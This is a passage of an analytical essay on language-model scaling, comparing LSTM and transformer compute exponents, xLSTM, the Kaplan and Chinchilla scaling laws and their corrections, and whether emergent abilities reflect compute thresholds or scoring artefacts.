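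During training, the LSTM passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from all 128, which probably made the gap larger. But 128 tokens is a short text, and results from Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the transformer's lead would grow with longer texts. The comparison also measures training in FLOP rather than hours, so it leaves out the LSTM's lower utilisation, which would add to the transformer's practical advantage.

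### Why unequal exponents make the gain grow

Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute C_L and a transformer trained with compute C_T reach the same reducible loss:

a_L × C_L^(−α_L) = a_T × C_T^(−α_T)

Solving for the transformer's compute gives:

C_T = (a_T / a_L)^(1/α_T) × C_L^(α_L/α_T)

The gain is therefore:

gain = C_L / C_T = (a_L / a_T)^(1/α_T) × C_L^(1 − α_L/α_T)

Everything before the multiplication sign is constant. If the two exponents are equal, the power of C_L is 0 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer's exponent is larger, the power is positive and the gain keeps rising as compute grows.

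With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues report, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9 (10^0.28).

The two measured gains provide a check. Going from a reducible loss of 3.4 to 2.5 means cutting it by a factor of 1.36:

- The LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much compute.
- The transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much.
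- The gain rises by 98/27, or about 3.6 times, which takes it from 7.9 to about 29.

Under the same formula, the fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer meet at around 5e12 FLOP, about half a second's work for one of the processors that trained the first transformer. The exact crossing point is unreliable because it is so far below the measured range. Within that range, the transformer was always more efficient, by a factor of several even for the smallest models. This counts against the earlier work that Sanderson and colleagues cite, in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, and against a compute threshold below which transformers would have been useless for ordinary text.

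### How far the fits can be extended

The gain grows as the transformer's training compute to the power α_T/α_L − 1, which is about 0.39. It is 29 for a transformer trained with about 3.4e16 FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about nine million times that, so the gain at its scale would be about 9,000,000^0.39, or 500, times larger. An LSTM would then need some 15,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 to match a modern transformer trained with GPT-3's compute.

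Small errors in the exponent make a large difference over such a wide range. The table below varies the LSTM's exponent and keeps the gain of 29 and the transformer's exponent fixed.

| LSTM exponent | Gain at GPT-3's training compute | FLOP for an equally good LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0605 | 160,000 | 5e28 |
| 0.066 | 21,000 | 6.5e27 |
| 0.067 | 15,000 | 4.6e27 |
| 0.068 | 11,000 | 3.3e27 |
| 0.0735 | 2,000 | 6.4e26 |

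The values 0.066 and 0.068 are the ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval that Gundlach and colleagues report. That interval covers only the scatter of points around the line, and they expect larger errors from imperfect tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of dataset. The outer rows change the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, the same change they used to test their estimate of total progress up to 2023. With the LSTM's loss at 1e16 FLOP held fixed, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, with a central figure of 3,360.

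Despite this uncertainty, a plain LSTM would need at least 32 times GPT-4's training compute, or close to it, to match a GPT-3-sized transformer in every row of the table. Unless the LSTM's line becomes steeper at larger sizes, nobody could have trained an LSTM of this design to that level by 2023. This conclusion depends on the lines staying straight across seven powers of ten, which is doubtful. The extrapolation for 2017 is much shorter. On the fitted lines, the 77-fold gain corresponds to an LSTM run of a few times 1e19 FLOP, similar to the published estimate for Google's recurrent translation system GNMT.

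### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Earlier research mostly found that architecture has little effect on exponents. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design, had the same exponent. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in exponents between two transformer layouts and a hybrid of transformer and LSTM. If these results apply generally, the transformer's gain should be roughly constant, and the growing gap may come from how Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs.

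Neither study directly compares LSTMs with transformers, though. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent networks with each other, and every model in the later study contained transformer layers. Both studies also measured how loss falls with more training text, not with more compute. The closest precedent is a 2021 study of acoustic models for speech, in which Droppo and Elibol found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs.

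Tuning is a more serious objection. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They took most of their LSTM's settings from a single 10-million-parameter model and tuned the learning rate. They acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. Something similar happened with SGD, an old and simple method of updating parameters. For years researchers thought it much worse than Adam for training transformers, until they found that small batches and the right settings removed most of the difference.

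Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, provide evidence on both points. They trained a standard transformer and several variants with up to about 1e20 FLOP, and tuned a separate recipe for each design. One variant uses a boundary operator, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. This adds no parameters and almost no compute. The variant's gain over the standard transformer was 1.12 times at 1e18 FLOP and 1.25 times at 1e20.

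Their best variant also becomes deeper during training. Partway through, the training program copies the middle layers, inserts the copies and continues training the larger network. This gave a gain of 1.30 times at 1e18 FLOP and 1.55 times at 1e20. Simply making a standard transformer deeper gave a gain of about 1.08 times at every scale, so it changed the constant but not the exponent.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their fits held beyond the range they had measured, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do for LSTMs. They trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fits, and its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. At that scale the gain was 1.8 times. They project a gain of 2.7 times at 1e25 FLOP, which is about 10,000 times the compute of that run.

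These results make it more plausible that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, because they show that architecture can affect the exponent. But over a hundredfold increase in compute, the gain of the best variant rose by only about a fifth, while the fits for LSTMs and transformers imply a 3.6-fold increase.

They also strengthen the objection about tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Using settings chosen for another architecture can therefore hide a real difference, and some of the earlier studies may have missed differences for this reason. It can also make a neglected architecture appear to scale badly, and researchers have worked on the LSTM far less than on the transformer since 2017. The transformer probably does have a steeper exponent than the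 older LSTM, since experiments on both text and speech support this, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

### A recurrent network that keeps up

A redesigned recurrent network can compete with transformers at billions of parameters. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM, with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. The 672 training runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5e22 FLOP each. Together they took 3.2e23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3. For any given amount of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers.

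Like a transformer, an xLSTM alternates layers that combine information from different tokens with layers that process each token separately. It replaces attention with a recurrent cell that, unlike the older LSTM's, can process a training text in parallel. The cell's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so it needs less computation than attention on long texts.

The main comparison used windows of 8,192 tokens, at which attention uses much of a transformer's compute. An xLSTM can use that compute for more parameters. Beck and colleagues found that compute-optimal models of the two designs had about the same loss at the same size, but that the xLSTM was larger for a given compute budget. The xLSTM's advantage grew with longer windows, and it remained at 2,048 tokens, the window GPT-3 used.

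Beck and colleagues found a slightly higher exponent for the transformer than for xLSTM at every ratio of training text to parameters they compared. With 22 tokens per parameter, the fitted exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. (The researchers did not subtract a floor from the loss, so these values can't be compared with those for the older LSTM.) If both trends held at larger scales, xLSTM's gain would shrink by about 14 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. The differences are small enough that better tuning of either model could reverse them.

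The tuning may also have favoured xLSTM. Beck and colleagues trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, although they adjusted learning rates. A borrowed recipe mattered a lot in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a transformer with its own recipe might have closed some of the gap. Three of the five authors on Beck's paper work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. The paper also compares only loss, and an average over all tokens can hide a weakness at recalling specific details from far back in the text. xLSTM is more likely to lose such details because its state has a fixed length.

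Even so, these runs are strong evidence that some recurrent networks can make use of large amounts of compute. The limit seems to come from the older LSTM's design, particularly its sequential training and small state. But xLSTM appeared in 2024, and its designers could draw on seven years of work on transformers, including the layout of alternating layers. Its success shows that large language models can be built from recurrent networks, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone would have worked out how by 2020.

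### A world without transformers

The question of what would have happened without the transformer is part of a wider disagreement about how abruptly AI progresses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects progress to be fairly gradual, because a method that works very well usually follows one that works slightly less well. On this view, one idea can cause a sudden jump only in the unusual case where existing methods stop improving at, say, 1e25 FLOP, researchers can afford 1e30, and someone finds a method that can use the rest. The transformer doesn't fit this description well, since it arrived before anyone was using very large amounts of compute on language models.

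The opposing argument is that the transformer fits the description in every respect except its date. Recurrent networks belonged to a different family, more than a few small changes away from the transformer, and could not make use of the compute that transformers later used. Without the transformer, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a large recurrent model, seen little improvement and stopped. Language models would have stayed below about 100 million parameters, and researchers would have regarded the field as mature. Chips would have kept improving, so whoever eventually found the transformer would have had a large stock of unused hardware, and a longer delay would have led to a bigger jump.

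People who make this argument cite the lack of a recurrent network the size of GPT-3 in the years after 2017, which is weak evidence because researchers had the transformer and good reason to work on it instead. Without it, some researchers would have worked on recurrent networks, convolutional networks or designs that nobody has tried. Some people expected most differences between architectures to fade at large scale once engineers had removed a few bottlenecks. xLSTM is an example of what that work might have produced.

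The answer also depends on which idea is assumed to be missing. A long delay would be plausible if nobody had proposed attention or everyone had ignored it, but that history differs from the real one by more than a single discovery. Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs before 2017. If the only missing step was to build a network out of attention, that step was much smaller. Many groups were working on closely related models, and it is hard to believe that they would all have overlooked it for ten years.

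The measurements of Gundlach and colleagues support part of each position. Their LSTMs kept improving as compute grew, so the claim that recurrent networks could not benefit from it is exaggerated. But they improved slowly enough to make large runs a poor investment. A company that raised its LSTM's training compute a hundredfold would have cut the reducible loss by about 27 per cent, and it could not have been sure that the trend would continue.

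Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for the training compute of leading models. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 was worth roughly three years of growth. If the transformer had arrived in 2020 instead, and compute had grown just as fast in the meantime, the gain would have been about 260 times by their figures, or nearly four years of growth. The three-year delay would have increased the gain by less than one year's worth of compute growth.

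The assumption about growth is doubtful, because companies built larger clusters partly in response to the results of training transformers on them. Without those results, chips would still have improved for graphics, image recognition and scientific computing, but few people would have assembled thousands of them to train a language model. If the transformer had been invented in 2020, better processors would have been available, but probably nobody would have been ready to pay for a training run the size of GPT-3's.

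## The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, its researchers had a formula that related a model's loss to the compute used to train it. DeepMind published a better formula in 2022, and evidence that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had trained on. These formulas are relevant to timing because they show whether language models needed a minimum amount of compute before they improved, and because they gave companies a reason to pay for larger training runs.

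### Loss as a power of compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured how the loss changed with model size, the amount of text and training compute. Each relationship was a power law as long as the other factors weren't holding the model back. For compute, they found:

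L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the training compute of a run with the best model size for its budget, plenty of text and small batches. (A batch is the set of tokens a model processes for each update of its parameters.) C₀ is a constant of about 2.7e28 FLOP, whose value depends on how researchers split the text into tokens. The formula gives a loss of 2.35 at 1e21 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent.

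The exact shape of the network mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Switching from a transformer to an LSTM made a bigger difference.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that researchers were training their models for too long, usually until the loss had almost stopped falling. They estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped much earlier, would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute.

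This power law can't hold forever, because it would have the loss keep falling toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found a conflict in their own results. If companies divided compute as the paper recommended, the amount of training text would grow so slowly that models would eventually have too little for the loss to keep falling as fast as the power law predicted. They expected this to happen at about 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The central estimate is less than three times GPT-3's training compute.

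### Loss as a function of size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question of how to divide compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They found the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute.
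- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. The best size was always somewhere in the middle, because small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The formula was:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

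According to all three methods, model size and training data should increase in about equal proportion. With ten times as much compute, a company should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. The first two methods also gave a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 per parameter.

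DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4 per cent in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. Chinchilla's training also used a better rule for updating parameters and a slightly different mix of text, so the division of compute between parameters and tokens may not explain the whole gain.

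### The corrected constants

The constants that DeepMind published for its formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave different values:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
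|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault made the results look far too precise. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

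Rounding caused a further error. The paper gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a run of 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI warned in *Chinchilla Scaling*, its summary of the work, that many results based on the published constants, including some of its own, might need revision.

The correction supports DeepMind's main conclusion. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla's own design. The corrected constants imply about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15.2 per cent from those given by a standard formula, but that the best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever sizes they used.

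### The formula at four levels of compute

To find the compute-optimal model for a budget C, replace D with C / (6N), using the 6ND rule, and look for the N with the lowest loss. At that point, making the model slightly larger reduces the size penalty by exactly as much as the loss of training text increases the data penalty:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving for N gives:

N = G × (C / 6)^a, where a = β / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α + β))

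With the corrected constants, a is 0.5126 and G is 0.1196. At 1e21 FLOP, the best model has about 2.8 billion parameters and trains on 60 billion tokens. Its loss is 1.817 + 0.250 + 0.238, or about 2.31. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss with the published constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 260 million | 6.4 billion | 2.93 | 2.92 |
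| 1e21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 1e23 | 29 billion | 570 billion | 2.03 | 1.99 |
| 2e25 | 450 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.90 | 1.82 |

At these losses, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 19, 1 in 10, 1 in 7.6 and 1 in 6.7, respectively. The last row is at GPT-4 scale but does not describe GPT-4, because the formula applies to models that use all their parameters on every token and are trained on DeepMind's own collection of text. The last row is also an extrapolation, because its compute of 2e25 FLOP is several thousand times the largest of the nine fixed budgets.

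With the best N and D at every budget, the loss depends on compute alone:

L(C) ≈ 1.817 + 2,710 × C^(−0.1783)

This curve falls smoothly at every value of C. Doubling the compute removes about 12 per cent of the reducible loss at both 1e19 and 2e25 FLOP. The absolute gains are largest at the start. A 100-fold increase from 1e19 to 1e21 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.62, while a 200-fold increase from 1e23 to 2e25 lowers it by only 0.13. The scaling law therefore gives no compute threshold below which training a transformer is pointless.

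### Adding a threshold

To get a threshold from the formula, one has to add a level of loss at which a model becomes useful. The compute needed to reach that level then follows from the curve:

| Loss required | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.1e21 |
| 2.2 | 3.9e21 |
| 2.1 | 2.1e22 |
| 2.0 | 2.5e23 |
| 1.9 | 2.1e25 |

The required compute is extremely sensitive to the loss chosen. Lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 multiplies the compute by about 12, and lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 multiplies it by another 85. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models, these increases take about 1.7 and 3.1 years. The fit also becomes less reliable close to the floor. With the published constants, a loss of 1.9 requires about 1e24 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure in the table.

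Choosing the right level is difficult because small differences in loss can matter a lot. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla about 1.97, yet their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points, though some of that difference may come from the other changes in Chinchilla's training. The right level would also depend on the use, since a much higher loss is acceptable in a program that suggests the next word on a phone than in one that answers medical questions.

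Any such threshold also depends on the training method. If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at the required loss, the threshold falls to a tenth of its old value. The claim that useful language models needed 1e23 FLOP is therefore partly a claim about the methods of the time.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.50. The difference in predicted model size becomes large when compute grows by several powers of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually during training, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so their short runs ended before the rate had fallen much. Two later studies found that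 the schedule accounts for little of the disagreement.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, mainly the vocabulary table, because this made their trends cleaner. The table is a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained small models. Pearce and Song estimate that the table makes up half of the parameters in a model with about 20 million.

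Leaving the embeddings (the vocabulary table) out of the parameter count inflates the exponent. As a small model grows, its other parameters grow faster than the total, so counting only those makes the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan and colleagues' study by applying DeepMind's formula to the study's smaller range of model sizes and incomplete parameter count, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models of their own, with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

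Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' training set-up and changed one part at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

| Training set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the original | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
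| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This made their compute estimates about 10 per cent too low for the larger models and about 90 per cent too low for the smallest.

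Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which for a small model could exceed the optimal number of tokens for the whole run. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was optimal to get past the warm-up. This made the optimal number of tokens seem to start high and grow slowly with compute, so it seemed best to use most of any extra compute to make models larger.

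Batch size caused a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues usually used about 524,000 tokens per batch, so a short run had only a few hundred updates. They knew this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. Better tuning and a shorter warm-up lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in large ones, so badly tuned small runs can make a scaling law look steeper than it is.

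Both groups attribute much of the error to leaving out parts of the model that depend on vocabulary size. They differ on how much was left for other causes to explain, partly because Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected exponent. Their experiments also suggest that a shortage of compute did not cause the error. No run in Porian and colleagues' main experiments needed more than about 2.6e19 FLOP, and Pearce and Song's largest run took less than a thousandth of that. OpenAI could have afforded these experiments in 2020. But both groups knew which result they were trying to explain, so finding the mistake the first time was harder than the compute they used suggests.

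### What the mistake cost

In a small run, training a model of the wrong size wastes little compute because the loss changes slowly around the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. At 1e21 FLOP, the best size is about 4.7 billion parameters under their law and about 2.9 billion under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. DeepMind trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one did better, but by the corrected formula the larger one wastes only about a tenth of the compute.

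The waste grew as companies trained larger models without using more text. The corrected formula gives the following comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP used | FLOP needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2e23 | 1.9e23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0e23 | 2.5e23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6e23 | 2.9e23 |

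GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as it needed, equivalent to about four months of compute growth at 4.2 times a year. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model, the factor was almost 3, or about nine months. Following Kaplan and colleagues' exponent up to 2e25 FLOP would have meant training a model of about 6.5 trillion parameters on 520 billion tokens and wasting about nine tenths of the compute. These estimates may be too low for the most oversized models, since Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts.

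The mistake may have delayed useful products by more than one would estimate from the training figures, because a model four times as large also takes about four times as much compute to write each word. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Chinchilla was much cheaper to run than Gopher, and running costs affect when a model becomes worth paying for.

### Why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain their results. A popular suggestion is that the power laws come from the text. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. If facts and skills are distributed the same way, a model that learns the common ones first will improve quickly and then more slowly, and its loss will follow a power law too.

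*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tested whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. The researchers created a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by moving at random from one point to a neighbouring one. Every point had roughly the same number of links, so none was very common or very rare in the way that some words are. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in the sequence.

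The loss still followed power laws as model size and data increased. The power law's average squared error was about a seventh of the best exponential curve's for model size, and about a twenty-fourth for data. These results are good evidence that scaling laws don't require text to have any special statistical property.

The exponents seem to depend on the data. On the random network, the exponent for model size was about 1.0, compared with 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly simple imitations of English, which they generated with small transformers or a table of word pairs. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

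Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a 100-token context on real text and reproduced the main results of the earlier scaling studies. They also reproduced the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla by either counting or excluding the embedding parameters. Discovering that loss falls predictably therefore doesn't require large, deep models. Scaling laws on a smaller random network were visible in runs of 1e13 to 1e16 FLOP, and a machine that sustains 1e10 FLOP/s could do the largest of these in about 12 days.

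The idea of scaling laws is also much older than large language models. Barkeshli and colleagues trace it to work from 1993, and Kaplan and colleagues cite two papers from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to dataset size. Researchers probably could have found scaling laws earlier. But a power law for a toy problem, or for a method that improves very slowly, doesn't justify buying a supercomputer. OpenAI had a law for a method that improved quickly enough to be worth scaling up.

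### Where the laws fail

The Chinchilla formula is useful for rough calculations, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D made smaller errors. They recommend giving up the formula because it has little theoretical support. However, the network is harder to interpret and can't be written in one line.

Extrapolation is a harder test. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one that combines features of both laws. The two had similar errors on the most distant predictions when fitted to a full set of runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the newer one's when they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that their line for the best model size curved slightly at large budgets, which they thought might mean that their law still recommended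 models that were too large.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who found that better text favours a larger model trained on fewer tokens. DeepMind's runs mostly avoided repeating text, so they show little about what happens when a company runs out of new text. At 1e21 FLOP, a compute-optimal run needs more than twice as much text as Kaplan and colleagues had in their dataset.

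Companies now deliberately exceed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model for much longer. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter.

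### Scaling laws as a reason to spend

The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found reduced the uncertainty that, in Dynomight's view, had kept anyone from building a large language model earlier. A company could then train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the result of an expensive run. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger models would continue to improve, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

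GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study. Porian and colleagues say that the Kaplan law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it led the field to train larger and larger models. The scaling study and GPT-3 also shared staff. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, helped write the transformer code for the scaling experiments.

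This is reasonable evidence that the law affected how companies used their compute, but it doesn't show how much later GPT-3 would have appeared without it. OpenAI had already increased the size of its models before the law was available, and GPT-3's results probably persuaded other companies more than a graph of losses did. The law's influence also depended on people having enough compute to act on it. A researcher who found the same law in 2005 would have needed a much faster computer and someone willing to pay for it.

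By 2023, OpenAI was using scaling laws to forecast individual runs. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. It fitted a power law with a floor, as in the Chinchilla formula, and reported that the prediction was accurate. If GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP, the largest of the smaller runs took no more than 2e21, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

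A prediction over such a large range requires careful fitting. The two sets of Chinchilla constants give losses within about 0.01 of each other at 1e21 FLOP, but at 2e25 FLOP the losses differ by 0.08, almost as much as the remaining reducible loss. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat its calculation. If the forecast was as good as the company reported, it removed much of the risk that an expensive run would end with a disappointing loss. But OpenAI could not tell from the forecast what the model would be able to do at that loss, which is what customers pay for.

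## Abilities that seem to appear at a certain scale

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Scores on many tests, however, stayed at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then rose sharply. These jumps are the strongest evidence for compute thresholds, because a training run with slightly less compute would apparently not have improved the scores at all.

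Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered such cases from earlier papers. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the scores of the smaller models. Their list gives the training compute of the first model in which each ability appeared:

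| Ability | Model | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3e22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1e23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1e23 |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | Google's PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5e24 |

If these were fixed thresholds, a laboratory with a tenth of GPT-3's compute could have trained a model that could add three-digit numbers, but the model would have scored no better than chance on exam questions.

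The Word in Context benchmark provides the best evidence that compute was the limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute. More compute was therefore enough, though nobody showed that it was necessary.

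The other figures are less precise than they look, because each is the training compute of a particular model and there are wide gaps between models. On MMLU, models trained with about 1e22 FLOP scored no better than chance, while those with 3e23 to 5e23 did much better. The score could have started to rise anywhere in that thirtyfold gap, which equals more than two years of growth at 4.2 times a year. The threshold also varied between model families. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2e22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA needed about 1e23. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 other tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, although it had fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues thought that better data and changes in architecture might explain this, and they did not claim that any ability required a specific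 scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds that claims of emergence also assume that the model didn't memorise the answers from its training text.

### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues found thresholds for methods as well as abilities. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only from about 1e23 FLOP. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped a model with 68 billion. A group that tried either method at 1e21 FLOP would probably have given up on it, because both methods needed more compute to be useful.

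But better methods soon lowered the scale that instruction tuning seemed to require. Sanh and colleagues got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train InstructGPT, and human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models. A GPT-3 model of that size took about 2.3e21 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, less than a fiftieth of the compute at which instruction tuning had first helped.

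### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A common rule gives 1 point for an answer that is correct in every token and 0 for anything else. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is:

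share of exact answers ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

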